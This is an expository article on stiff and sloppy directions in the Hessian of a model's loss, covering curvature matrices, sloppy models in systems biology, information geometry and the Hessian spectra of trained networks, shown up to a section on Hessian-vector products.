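# Stiff and sloppy directions in the Hessian of a model's loss, and what they imply for training and prediction

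## Curvature of the loss and what it says about parameters

When a model with many adjustable parameters is near its best fit to the data, small changes in a few combinations of parameters make the fit much worse, while large changes in most other combinations barely affect it. The sensitive combinations are called stiff and the others sloppy. The terms come from people who fit models to scientific data, mostly in biology and physics, but trained neural networks show a related pattern. The distinction matters for how fast training proceeds and how much a data set can reveal about a model's parameters. It also helps explain how a model can predict well even when nobody knows its parameters precisely.

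A model's parameters, written together as θ, are the weights and biases in a neural network. For an input x, the model computes an output f(x, θ), and a criterion such as the squared error compares that output with the right answer y. The loss L(θ) is the average of this criterion over the data, and training changes θ to reduce it. The gradient of L is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. A model with a million parameters therefore has a Hessian with a million rows and a million columns.

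### The quadratic approximation

Suppose that L has a minimum at θ₀, and take a small step δ away from it. Taylor's theorem gives

L(θ₀ + δ) = L(θ₀) + ∇L(θ₀)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + terms of third and higher order.

Because θ₀ is a minimum, no small step can lower the loss, so the gradient ∇L(θ₀) is zero. For a small step δ, the terms of the Taylor expansion above second order are negligible. The step therefore raises the loss by ΔL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian at θ₀.

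Written out in the original parameters, this expression is full of cross terms, products of one parameter's shift with another's. A change of axes removes them. The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a complete set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, each satisfying Heᵢ = λᵢeᵢ for some number λᵢ, its eigenvalue. Let cᵢ be the distance that the step δ covers along eᵢ. Then

ΔL ≈ ½ Σ λᵢcᵢ².

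Each eigendirection is a combination of parameters that contributes to the excess loss independently of the others, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along it. The formula is the same as the one for energy stored in a set of springs, and Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, use that comparison: the eigenvalues are the stiffnesses of springs that hold the parameters at their best setting. If one tolerates an excess loss of ε, the parameters may move by √(2ε/λᵢ) along eigendirection i. A hundredfold drop in curvature therefore buys only a tenfold increase in freedom. (The "stiff equations" of numerical analysis are something else, namely differential equations whose fast and slow time scales differ so much that simple solvers must take tiny steps.)

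### A two-parameter example

Let a model have two parameters, a and b, both measured from their best values, and define u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Let the excess loss be

½(100u² + 0.01v²).

The eigendirections are u and v, with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.005, u can move by 0.01 in either direction and v by 1. The sum a + b is √2 times u, so the data determine it to within about 0.014. The difference a − b can be off by about 1.4. Individually, a and b are known much less precisely than their sum, because each contains a share of v and can be wrong by about 0.7 if the other is wrong by nearly the same amount in the opposite direction.

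Testing parameters one at a time makes it easy to miss this trade-off. In the original coordinates, the Hessian's diagonal entries are both 50.005 and its off-diagonal entries are both 49.995. If a moves while b is held fixed, the loss reaches the tolerance after a shift of only 0.014, which makes a look fifty times better determined than it is. This test ignores the off-diagonal entries, which contain the information about the trade-off.

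The same thing happens in a standard model from biochemistry. The Michaelis–Menten equation gives the rate of an enzyme reaction as k[E][S]/(K + [S]), where k is the enzyme's turnover rate, [E] its concentration, [S] the concentration of the substance it acts on, and K a constant that sets where the reaction saturates. Monsalve-Bravo, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations*, generated five noisy measurements at values of [S] so high that the rate had levelled off at k[E]. One eigenvalue dominated, and its eigendirection was the product k[E]. Their reference values were 100 per minute and 5 micromolar, but 50 and 10 would fit the measurements exactly as well. They worked with the logarithms of the parameters, in which a product becomes a sum, so the stiff combination is a + b again. (The choice of logarithms is not innocent, because eigenvalues depend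 on the coordinates.)

### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the residual term

Curvature in the loss has two sources, and it pays to keep them apart. Take a model with a single output and a loss of half the average squared error, and write rₙ for the error on example n, that is, output minus target. Differentiating twice gives

H = average of ∇fₙ∇fₙᵀ + average of rₙ∇²fₙ.

The first average is the Gauss–Newton matrix, G, which needs only first derivatives of the outputs. The second is the residual term. Along any unit direction w, the curvature in G is the average of (∇fₙ·w)², the squared rate at which the outputs change as the parameters move along w. An average of squares cannot be negative, so G has no negative eigenvalues, and any negative curvature in H must come from the residual term. Classification networks usually minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given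 to the right answer. For cross-entropy, the formula for G includes an extra factor for the curvature of the criterion. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) explains that G still has no negative eigenvalues as long as the criterion is convex in the outputs. It also describes G as the Hessian of a simpler problem, which keeps the same criterion but replaces the model with its linear approximation at the current parameters.

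Dangel and colleagues work out the split for the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + α(y − x²)², an old test case for optimizers. The Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix differ only in the top left entry, by 4α(x² − y). Set α to 100. At x = 0, y = 1, far from the minimum, the Hessian has eigenvalues −398 and 200, while the Gauss–Newton matrix has 2 and 200. At the minimum, x = y = 1, both errors are zero and the matrices coincide, with eigenvalues of about 1,002 and 0.4, so even this function of two variables has a stiff direction and a sloppy one. The matrices also coincide for any least-squares model that fits its data perfectly, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) note in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*.

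### When the Hessian is the Fisher information matrix

Much of the literature on sloppy models uses a third matrix, the Fisher information matrix F from statistics. Its definition treats the model's output as a probability distribution over possible answers. F measures how well the distributions before and after a small parameter step δ can be told apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is ½ δᵀFδ to leading order. The definition does not use the observed answers. For squared error (read as Gaussian noise of unit variance) and for the usual softmax form of cross-entropy, F is the Gauss–Newton matrix, so the Hessian differs from F only by the residual term.

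Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, describe both the Hessian and the Fisher matrix as averages of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian uses answers from the data, while the Fisher matrix uses answers drawn from the model. The two matrices are therefore equal if the model's distribution matches that of the data. They are also equal, at any setting of the parameters, if the second derivatives do not depend on the answers, as in linear regression.

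*FIT* (2022) proves the first case by differentiating −log p twice, which gives two terms, −∇²p/p and ∇p∇pᵀ/p². Averaged over p, the first is minus the second derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1. The second averages to the Fisher matrix, which therefore equals the Hessian. This holds even when predictions are imperfect. In regression with noisy data, the individual errors rₙ are not zero at the true parameters, but they average to zero for each input, so the residual term does too. For regression, *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) uses this equality to show that the two matrices have the same rank and spectrum at the optimum.

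The equality generally fails away from the optimum, as in the Rosenbrock example. It can also fail at the optimum if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the data. Suppose a model's only output is θ² and every observation is −1. The best available setting is θ = 0. The output has zero slope there, so the Fisher information is zero and θ looks perfectly sloppy. But the loss is ½(θ² + 1)², whose second derivative at zero is 2, all of it due to the error that the model cannot remove.

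How much this matters in a real network is an empirical question. Thomas and colleagues bound the distance between the two matrices by a measure of mismatch between the model's distribution and the data's, but that measure tracks the loss poorly, because one example to which the model gives almost no probability can inflate it. They also shrank images to 7 by 7 grey pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly for logistic regression and several small networks. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix pointed in different directions early in training, but soon became closely aligned and similar in overall size. This is reasonably good evidence that one can replace the other late in the training of small classifiers, but only weak evidence that the same holds in a large language model.

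The average outer product of the gradients on the actual data is often called the "empirical Fisher". It measures noise in the gradient and need not approximate F, even with unlimited data. For example, in least-squares estimation of a mean, H and F are both the identity matrix, but the "empirical Fisher" at the optimum is the covariance of the data.

### Flat, nearly flat and negatively curved directions

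A small eigenvalue can mean several things, one of which is that some parameters can change together without affecting the loss. In a network with two weights and output w₁w₂x, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is constant along any curve on which w₁w₂ is constant. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) show in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* that every continuous change of parameters that preserves the loss gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue wherever the gradient vanishes. Elsewhere the Hessian may have some curvature along the same direction, but the Gauss–Newton matrix has none at any point if the change also preserves the outputs. Swapping two hidden units preserves the outputs too, but it is a discrete change and produces no zero eigenvalue.

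Nearly flat directions have a small positive eigenvalue, so the loss rises slowly along them. The enzyme model has one exactly flat direction and one nearly flat one. Its rate depends on k and [E] only through their product, so changing both while keeping the product fixed leaves the loss unchanged, whatever the measurements. The constant K does affect the rate, but the effect is tiny at high [S]. Kühn and Rosenow argue that many nearly flat directions in a network are symmetries that a nonlinearity has slightly broken. On a computer, an eigenvalue of zero is hard to distinguish from one of a trillionth without an argument about the model's structure. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) reports large flat subspaces in networks whose residual term is not negligible, so flatness is not only a property of the Gauss–Newton part.

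Along a direction of negative curvature, the slope decreases as one moves, so if the gradient is zero the loss falls on both sides. A true minimum has no such directions, but networks in training do. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters, and found negative curvature throughout. After the initial warm-up, it was at most a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature, measured in coordinates that allow for the optimizer's rescaling of each parameter. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports very large negative eigenvalues in an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. That result deserves less weight, and the paper calls the plot only indicative, because the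 researchers did not know what data the model had trained on, so the loss they measured may not be one that training had minimized.

### Two limits

The quadratic approximation is local, which matters most in sloppy directions because their low curvature makes long steps seem safe. When the two-weight network is trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1, using half the squared error, the Hessian at the minimum w₁ = w₂ = 1 has eigenvalues 2 and 0. A straight step along the flat eigendirection raises w₁ by s and lowers w₂ by s. The quadratic approximation predicts no excess loss at any distance, but the actual loss is ½s⁴, which is 0.00005 at s = 0.1 and 0.5 at s = 1, where the network's output is zero. The loss rises because the valley of zero loss is curved, so the straight step leaves it.

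Cai and colleagues found a more drastic failure when they replaced the loss at a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation and ran the optimizer on it. Negative curvature made the simulated run diverge at every step size, while real training from the same point stayed stable. Running many steps is a harsher test of the approximation than predicting the change in loss from one small displacement.

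The other limit is that training usually stops short of an exact minimum, so the gradient term dropped in the derivation is still present. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the size of the full gradient during training. It shrank on the image set CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, given a good optimizer. It hardly fell for GPT-2 and rose on the larger image set ImageNet, although the loss kept improving in both cases.

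A leftover gradient of a given size leaves the parameters much farther from the minimum in sloppy directions than in stiff ones. The distance to the minimum along each direction is the slope divided by the eigenvalue. If training stops with a slope of 0.001 along both u and v from the earlier example, that distance is 0.00001 in u and 0.1 in v. These are a thousandth and a tenth, respectively, of the ranges that the tolerance of 0.005 allowed.

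## How models of scientific data came to be called sloppy

The two-parameter example had curvatures of 100 and 0.01, a ratio of ten thousand. In the early 2000s, a group at Cornell University found a much wider spread of curvatures in a model with dozens of parameters. The model described how PC12 cells, a line of rat tumour cells, respond to two growth factors. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes the cells multiply, while nerve growth factor (NGF) makes them develop into nerve cells. Both activate an enzyme called Erk through a shared chain of proteins, but EGF activates it only briefly and NGF keeps it active.

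### The growth-factor model

In *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, Brown, Hill and colleagues modeled a signaling network with 28 differential equations and 48 rate parameters, few of which anyone had measured precisely. They fitted the model to 68 data points from fourteen time series recorded in four laboratories. Because the experiments used different units, they also had to fit eleven scale factors, so they had 59 adjustable numbers for 68 data points.

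A single best fit to so few data would have been close to arbitrary, so they collected many acceptable fits. They defined C as half the sum of squared errors, with each error divided by its measurement uncertainty, and used a random walk to draw parameter sets with probability proportional to e^(−C). They kept 704 of the more than 15,000 sets, spaced far enough apart in the walk to count as independent. For any quantity the model can compute, the average over the 704 sets is the prediction and the spread is its uncertainty.

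Every parameter varied widely across the 704 sets. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues report in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* that the 95% confidence interval for each of the 48 parameters spanned more than a factor of 50. The data were therefore compatible with values of the same parameter that differed fiftyfold. Yet most parameters looked important when Brown and colleagues varied them one at a time. Doubling any one of 37 parameters, with the others fixed, made the fit clearly worse. As in the two-parameter example, this test is misleading because the other parameters can compensate for the change if they are free to move too.

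The pattern was clearer in terms of eigendirections. Brown and colleagues used the logarithms of the parameters, so each eigendirection corresponds to a product of rates raised to various powers. About 80% of these products could vary by more than a factor of ten, some by many factors of ten, but a few were fairly well determined. The stiffest was roughly the ratio of the rates that switch off two proteins, Ras and Raf, to the rates that switch them on. Changing this ratio spoiled the fit in the first few minutes of the response. The next stiffest involved a feedback loop from Erk to an earlier protein, and had its largest effect on Ras activity after about half an hour.

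The stiff combinations were enough for some predictions. One branch of the network runs through an enzyme called PI3K, and Brown and colleagues had thought that this branch cuts short Erk's response to EGF. If so, blocking PI3K should prolong the response and make EGF turn the cells into nerve cells. The sampled models predicted, with little uncertainty, that blocking PI3K would do neither. The group then blocked PI3K with a drug and found that Erk's activity stayed brief and the cells did not change form.

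The prediction contradicted the modellers' own hypothesis, which counts in the model's favour. But the agreement with experiment was qualitative, and it is easier to be right in predicting that an intervention will change little than in predicting a large change. The model also predicted large changes for cells with defective Ras or defective Rap1, a relative of Ras. These predictions matched experiments too, though another group had already published those experiments.

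### Seventeen published models

This pattern might have been due to a shortage of data, since 68 measurements are not many for 59 unknowns. Gutenkunst and colleagues tested whether the pattern remained without that shortage. They collected 17 differential equation models from the systems biology literature, covering circadian rhythms, metabolism, cell division and signalling. The models had between about ten and more than two hundred parameters.

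For each model, they treated the published parameter values θ* as true and generated data from the model at those values. The loss at any other θ was half the squared difference between the time courses at θ and θ*, averaged over time, over every molecule in the model and, where feasible, over every condition in the original paper. They divided each difference by the molecule's maximum level to put all the molecules on one scale. Biochemical parameters come in different units and sizes, so they differentiated with respect to the logarithms of the parameters, which measures relative changes. At θ* the model fits these data perfectly, so the Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton matrix.

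All 17 spectra were broad, and all but one spanned more than a factor of 10⁶. A step along the sloppiest direction can therefore be a thousand times as long as one along the stiffest for the same change in behaviour. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between the important parameter combinations and the unimportant ones, so the line between stiff and sloppy depends on how much precision one wants.

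Gutenkunst and colleagues also measured how far the eigendirections were tilted away from the individual parameters. The parameter settings within a given tolerance form an ellipsoid. For each parameter, they divided the distance it can move alone before leaving the ellipsoid by the distance it can move when all the others may change too. If the ratio is 1, an eigendirection lies along that parameter's axis. In the two-parameter example, the distances are 0.014 and 0.7, so the ratio is 0.02. Very few parameters in the 17 models had a ratio near 1. Most eigendirections mixed many parameters, so it is hard to tell from a spectrum which parts of a model could be removed.

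Pinning down every parameter of a sloppy model takes a great deal of data. In the quadratic approximation, the variance of a parameter's logarithm is f²/N times the parameter's diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian, where N is the number of data points and f is their relative error. Gutenkunst and colleagues set f to 10% and gave each model 100 data points per parameter, far more than any real study of this kind has. For most of the models, many parameters still had confidence intervals whose upper end was more than twice the lower end. Adding more of the same data narrows these intervals slowly. If two eigenvalues differ by a factor of a million, the sloppy combination of parameters needs a million times as many data points to reach the precision of the stiff one.

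An alternative to fitting the parameters is to measure each one directly. Gutenkunst and colleagues tested this on the growth-factor model by predicting Erk activity in the blocked-PI3K experiment. Only 24 of the 48 parameters affect that prediction. They simulated measurements centred on the best-fit values, drew 1,000 parameter sets within the assumed errors, and computed the spread in predicted activity. For the prediction to be as precise as the one from fitting the original 68 data points, all 24 parameters had to be known to within 25%, which would be hard to achieve for even one parameter in a living cell.

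They then left one of the 24 unmeasured, the rate at which Raf activates the next protein in the chain, and assumed only that it lay within a range of a factor of 1,000. The prediction became too vague to be useful, even though every parameter was still better known than after the original fit. The same happened for about 18 of the 24 when each was left unmeasured in turn. Errors in separate measurements are independent, so they fall along stiff directions as readily as sloppy ones, whereas a fit to the system's behaviour leaves errors mainly in directions that hardly affect that behaviour.

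Both tests assume the model is correct, and the second concerns only one model, although other predictions from it proved equally fragile. The evidence for the spectra is stronger, and Gutenkunst and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for their wide spread. The data covered every molecule, so missing measurements cannot be the cause. Large differences in reaction speed could in principle spread the eigenvalues widely, but when the researchers set every rate and concentration in the growth-factor model to one, the eigenvalues still spread roughly evenly over five orders of magnitude.

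Sloppiness depends on the experiments. Gutenkunst and colleagues note that experiments that isolated each parameter in turn would not give a sloppy spectrum. Researchers dispute whether sloppiness makes parameters unidentifiable, and *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) uses the same PC12 model as a test case.

The quadratic formula for uncertainty can also be inaccurate. In *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) compared it with full sampling for the activity of Mek, the protein just before Erk, and found that it greatly overstated the uncertainty, especially at early times. In a sloppy direction the quadratic term is tiny by definition, so higher-order terms determine how far the parameters can move. In other cases the formula can understate the uncertainty, which is worse because a modeller may then reject a model that agrees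 with the data.

Sloppiness also offered a new explanation for an old puzzle, why biological networks are so robust to changes in their parameters. A 48-parameter model of the gene network that forms a fruit fly embryo's segments produces the right pattern for about one in 200 random parameter sets. If all 48 parameters mattered equally and independently, each would need about a 90% chance of having an acceptable value, which looks like remarkable tolerance. Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology*, point out that the model is sloppy, and if only five combinations of parameters matter, a 35% chance for each gives the same one in 200. They conclude that evolution need not have selected for this robustness, because networks of chemical reactions already depend on few combinations of their rates.

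### Polynomials and the Hilbert matrix

The pattern is not peculiar to biology. It appears in one of the simplest fitting problems there is, and there one can derive it by hand. Fit a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with the polynomial y(x) = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + … , and take as the loss half the squared difference from a target curve, integrated over the interval. The derivative of y with respect to pᵢ is xⁱ, so the Hessian's entry for pᵢ and pⱼ is

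Hᵢⱼ = ∫₀¹ xⁱxʲ dx = 1/(i + j + 1).

This is the Hilbert matrix, a standard example of a matrix that causes trouble in numerical work. For three coefficients, its rows are (1, 1/2, 1/3), (1/2, 1/3, 1/4) and (1/3, 1/4, 1/5), and its eigenvalues are about 1.41, 0.12 and 0.0027. The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is about 524 for three coefficients, 4.8 × 10⁵ for five and 1.6 × 10¹³ for ten. With ten coefficients, a step along the sloppiest direction must be four million times as long as one along the stiffest to change the curve by the same amount.

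This happens because the powers of x resemble one another. Between x = 0 and x = 1, x and its higher powers all rise from 0 to 1, and the higher powers stay low for longer. If one treats the functions as vectors, the cosine of the angle between x⁸ and x⁹ is 0.998. Raising the coefficient of one and lowering that of the other by the same amount therefore barely changes the curve. Changes to the coefficients can partly cancel even when there are only three. Adding 1 to p₀, subtracting 6 from p₁ and adding 6 to p₂ changes the curve by 1 − 6x + 6x², which stays between −0.5 and 1.

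A change of coordinates removes the spread in eigenvalues. In *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, Waterfall, Casey and colleagues write the same curve as c₀L₀ + c₁L₁ + c₂L₂ + …, where the Lᵢ are the shifted Legendre polynomials, scaled so that the integral of LᵢLⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first three are L₀ = 1, L₁ = √3(2x − 1) and L₂ = √5(6x² − 6x + 1). The integral of LᵢLⱼ is the Hessian's entry for cᵢ and cⱼ, so the Hessian is now the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are 1. The family of curves, the data and the best fit do not change.

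A spectrum alone cannot rule out that sloppiness is merely the result of badly chosen coordinates. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* that switching one rate from hertz to kilohertz multiplies its row and column of the Fisher matrix by 1,000, and that a suitable linear change of parameters turns the matrix into any other with positive eigenvalues.

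Waterfall and colleagues answer that the scientific question often determines which coordinates to use. A biochemist wants to know rate constants, and an arbitrary mixture of forty of them has no biological meaning. Also, in a nonlinear model, the change of coordinates that removes the spread in eigenvalues at the best fit does not remove it elsewhere. These are good reasons to study the spectrum in natural parameters, but they do not explain why so many models have this particular kind of spread.

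### The Vandermonde argument

Waterfall and colleagues begin their explanation with another old fitting problem, which is to recover the decay rates of a mixture of radioactive elements from its total signal, a sum of decaying exponentials. For twelve common elements, successive eigenvalues are nearly a factor of ten apart, and the sloppiest is 10¹⁰ times smaller than the stiffest, even though the model is correct and the data are complete.

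In their formula for the Hessian, the entry for rates γᵢ and γⱼ is proportional to γᵢγⱼ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)² if the parameters are the logarithms of the rates and the observations are evenly spaced in the logarithm of time. With two elements, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of only 2 if one element decays ten times as fast as the other, 17 if it decays twice as fast, and about 880 if it decays 10% faster. The closer the rates, the more similar their effects on the signal, and the harder it is to tell a rise in one from a rise in the other.

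For the general case, Waterfall and colleagues consider models with N interchangeable parameters, meaning that swapping any two leaves the outputs unchanged. They also assume that all the parameters lie close to a common value. The distance of parameter j from that value is εⱼ, and the typical size of these distances is ε. Because the parameters are interchangeable, the outputs depend on them only through the sums μ₁ = Σεⱼ, μ₂ = Σεⱼ², μ₃ = Σεⱼ³ and so on. The derivative of μₖ with respect to parameter j is kεⱼᵏ⁻¹. By the chain rule, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs is therefore a product AV, where V has the entry εⱼᵏ⁻¹ in row k and column j, and column k of A contains the outputs' sensitivities to μₖ, multiplied by k.

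V is a Vandermonde matrix. Its first row consists of ones, its second has entries of size ε, its third of size ε², and so on. At a perfect fit the Hessian is VᵀAᵀAV, and its mth largest eigenvalue is at most a constant times ε²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾. If ε is 0.1, each eigenvalue is typically about a hundred times smaller than the one before it, so the eigenvalues are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The first direction moves all the parameters together, while later directions move some up and others down, so that the parameters' effects cancel more and more completely.

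Waterfall and colleagues left one step as a conjecture, which they supported with perturbation theory and numerical tests. It concerns matrices of the form ESE, where E is diagonal with entries 1, ε, ε² and so on, and S is a fixed symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The bound is that the mth largest eigenvalue of ESE is at most ε²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ times the largest eigenvalue of S, and a standard fact about eigenvalues is enough to prove it. The mth largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the greatest curvature inside any subspace that leaves out only m − 1 dimensions. In the subspace that leaves out the first m − 1 coordinates, the curvature never exceeds this bound.

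The argument's assumptions are its weak point, because rates in a cell are not interchangeable and do not cluster around one value. Waterfall and colleagues suspect that real models contain several groups of nearly interchangeable parameters, each with its own evenly spaced spectrum. In support, they reproduced the statistics of exponentials with widely scattered rates by overlaying the spectra of several groups with narrower ranges of rates. This makes the idea plausible for sums of exponentials, but it remains a conjecture for the growth-factor model.

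The argument accounts for models that are not sloppy. When we fit a plane to scattered points in 48 dimensions, each coefficient multiplies a different measured quantity, so no coefficient can compensate for a change in another, and the eigenvalues are all roughly similar in size.

### The model manifold and the hyper-ribbon

To answer the objection about coordinates, one needs a description of sloppiness that does not mention parameters at all. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, introduce it with a sum of two exponentials,

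y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t), with θ₁ and θ₂ not negative.

If we observe y at three times, each pair of parameter values gives three predictions, which are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The points for all values of θ₁ and θ₂ form a curved surface called the model manifold, which contains every set of predictions the model can make. The measured data are also a point in this space, usually off the surface because of noise. A least-squares fit finds the point on the surface nearest to the data.

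The surface has three edges. The first is the line where θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, along which the surface folds over because swapping the two rates does not change the prediction. The second is the limit in which one rate goes to zero and its exponential becomes the constant 1. The third is the limit in which one rate goes to infinity and its exponential vanishes. The edges meet in three corners, where the prediction is 2, 1 or 0 at every time. Changing units, or switching from rates to lifetimes, relabels the points of the surface but does not move them.

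Distances along the surface therefore don't depend on the choice of parameters. To measure the manifold's width in a given direction, one starts at the best fit and follows a geodesic, the curved-surface version of a straight line, both ways until it reaches an edge. The width is the geodesic's length in units of the measurement noise. Quinn and colleagues collected these widths for models from several fields and again found that each was smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor, over many orders of magnitude. They call this shape a hyper-ribbon, because the length, width and thickness of an ordinary ribbon fall off just as steeply. According to Transtrum and colleagues, the square roots of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues approximate these widths well if the parameters are logarithms. This justifies the use of logarithms in the survey of 17 models.

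Data can determine all of a model's parameters well even when the model's possible predictions form a hyper-ribbon. The standard model of cosmology has a sloppy spectrum, but measurements of the cosmic microwave background are so precise that even the ribbon's smallest width is large compared with the noise.

Smoothness explains why the widths shrink. Suppose that every prediction is a power series in time, y(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … , that no coefficient exceeds 1 in size, and that all observations fall between t = −½ and t = ½. The coefficients may depend on any number of parameters in any way. Cutting the series off after N terms causes an error of at most

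(½)ᴺ + (½)ᴺ⁺¹ + … = 2 × (½)ᴺ,

which is 0.06 for five terms and 0.002 for ten. So even if the model has a thousand parameters, ten numbers describe each of its possible predictions to within 0.002.

Those ten numbers do not affect the predictions equally either. The allowed coefficients fill a cube, and the predictions at N times are the coefficients multiplied by a matrix with entries tⱼᵏ. This is another Vandermonde matrix, made from times instead of parameters. It squashes the cube into a skewed box with some sides much shorter than others. Its determinant, the factor by which it changes the volume, is the product of all the differences between pairs of times. For five equally spaced times from −½ to ½ it is about 0.0003, and for ten it is about 2 × 10⁻²². The model manifold must lie inside this thin box, to within the error from cutting off the series.

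In the polynomial example, Legendre coordinates make all the eigenvalues equal, but they do not enlarge the set of curves that bounded coefficients can produce, which is thin in any coordinates. The bound becomes weak if the observations extend close to the limit of smoothness. With times up to 0.9, it takes 66 terms to bring the error below 0.01.

*Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models* (2018) replaces the power series with Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a smooth function almost as well as any polynomials can. This gives an ellipsoid that contains the whole manifold, with each axis shorter than the one before by roughly a factor ρ. The smoother the predictions, the larger ρ is. Quinn and colleagues show that a single such ellipsoid contains the manifolds of three quite different models: sums of exponentials, the rate of an enzyme reaction, and the number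 of people infected in an epidemic.

These theorems set upper limits on the widths and apply to smooth curves in one or a few variables, such as time or temperature. They explain why a model of a cell's response over an hour has few effective degrees of freedom. A neural network with thousands of inputs can fit almost any data set, so in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) look for a different cause of the low-dimensional paths that networks follow in training.

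### Simpler models at the edges

If a manifold is very thin in some direction, every point on it is close to an edge, where a model with one fewer parameter makes nearly the same predictions. The models on the edges of the two-exponential surface are e^(−θt) + 1, e^(−θt) and 2e^(−θt), each with a single rate. Transtrum and Qiu turned this observation into a procedure, the manifold boundary approximation method, in *Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries* (2014).

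The modeler first computes the Fisher matrix at the current parameters and finds the eigendirection with the smallest eigenvalue. The modeler then follows a geodesic in that direction until it reaches an edge, identifies the limit the edge corresponds to, such as a rate going to zero, and takes that limit in the model's equations. The new model has one parameter fewer, and the modeler fits it to the old model's predictions. These steps repeat until another reduction would spoil the predictions.

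Freezing the sloppiest combination at its current value usually leaves the equations as complicated as before, because that combination involves nearly all the parameters. Following a geodesic to the edge avoids this problem. Transtrum and Qiu did this for a sum of exponentials with eight parameters, counting both rates and amplitudes. At the start, the sloppiest direction mixed many of them. Near the edge, the smallest eigenvalue became much smaller than the rest, and its eigenvector turned until it pointed along a single rate, which was going to zero. Physically, one element decays too slowly for its decay to show up during the experiment, so a constant can replace its exponential.

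They then applied the method to the PC12 model, reducing its 48 parameters to 12 and its 15 independent differential equations to 6. The smaller model fitted the same data and made the same predictions as the original. In some of the limits, a reaction switched off, reached equilibrium or became saturated. In others, a rate became very small while its effect further along the chain became very large. One chain of reactions with eight parameters became a direct link with a single parameter, the product of four of the original constants divided by three others. Each of these constants can affect the cell's behaviour, but only through this ratio.

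Transtrum and Qiu got the same final model when they repeated the reduction from several parameter sets that fitted equally well. This result addresses a doubt about the method, which starts from best-fit parameters even though these are very uncertain in a sloppy model. Others have since used the method on different kinds of systems, including ion channels in *Ion channel model reduction using manifold boundaries* and atomic nuclei in *Stability of the manifold boundary approximation method* (2022).

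The method also reproduces a known result from physics. In a chain of magnetic spins with a separate coupling between each pair of neighbours, an edge is a limit in which one coupling becomes infinite and locks two spins together. Removing every other spin this way gives the same chain as one step of the renormalization group, the standard technique for deriving a system's large-scale behaviour from its small-scale rules.

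A reduced model is specific to the data and predictions it was built for. Quinn and colleagues stress that a rate the method sends to zero may in reality be large, as long as the data do not constrain it, and a new experiment could make it matter again.

The method also needs a manifold whose boundaries have boundaries of their own, because each round removes one parameter by moving to a boundary of the one left by the previous round. Transtrum and Qiu give the example of polynomials whose squared coefficients sum to less than 1, where the method fails because the manifold is an ellipsoid, thin in many directions but with a smooth surface that has no edges. They argue that most scientific models have the required structure, since reactions, forces and couplings usually have natural extremes, but they offer no general proof. Some useful simplifications also lie in the interior of the manifold.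 For example, a coupling between two spins can be positive or negative, and the natural way to simplify it is to set it to zero.

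## What the Hessian spectra of trained networks look like

The largest of the 17 biochemical models had a couple of hundred parameters, so a computer could calculate its whole Hessian and find every eigenvalue. Neural networks are too big for this. With 270,000 parameters, a small network by current standards has a Hessian with 73 billion entries. With 168 million parameters, the Hessian has about 3 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would take more than 100 petabytes to store. Researchers therefore estimate the spectrum by multiplying the Hessian by a limited number of vectors. This method estimates the large eigenvalues of stiff directions well but the small eigenvalues of sloppy directions badly, so any claim that a network is sloppy depends on how accurately its smallest eigenvalues were measured.

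### Hessian-vector products

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector v takes only gradients. If the parameters move a small distance ε along v, the gradient changes by about εHv, so

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

This takes two gradient computations, whatever the size of the model. Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients during training, can also compute Hv exactly. Diego Granziol and Khurshid Juarev chose finite differences for *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* because very large models are split across many processors, and two ordinary gradient passes work without changing how the model is split.

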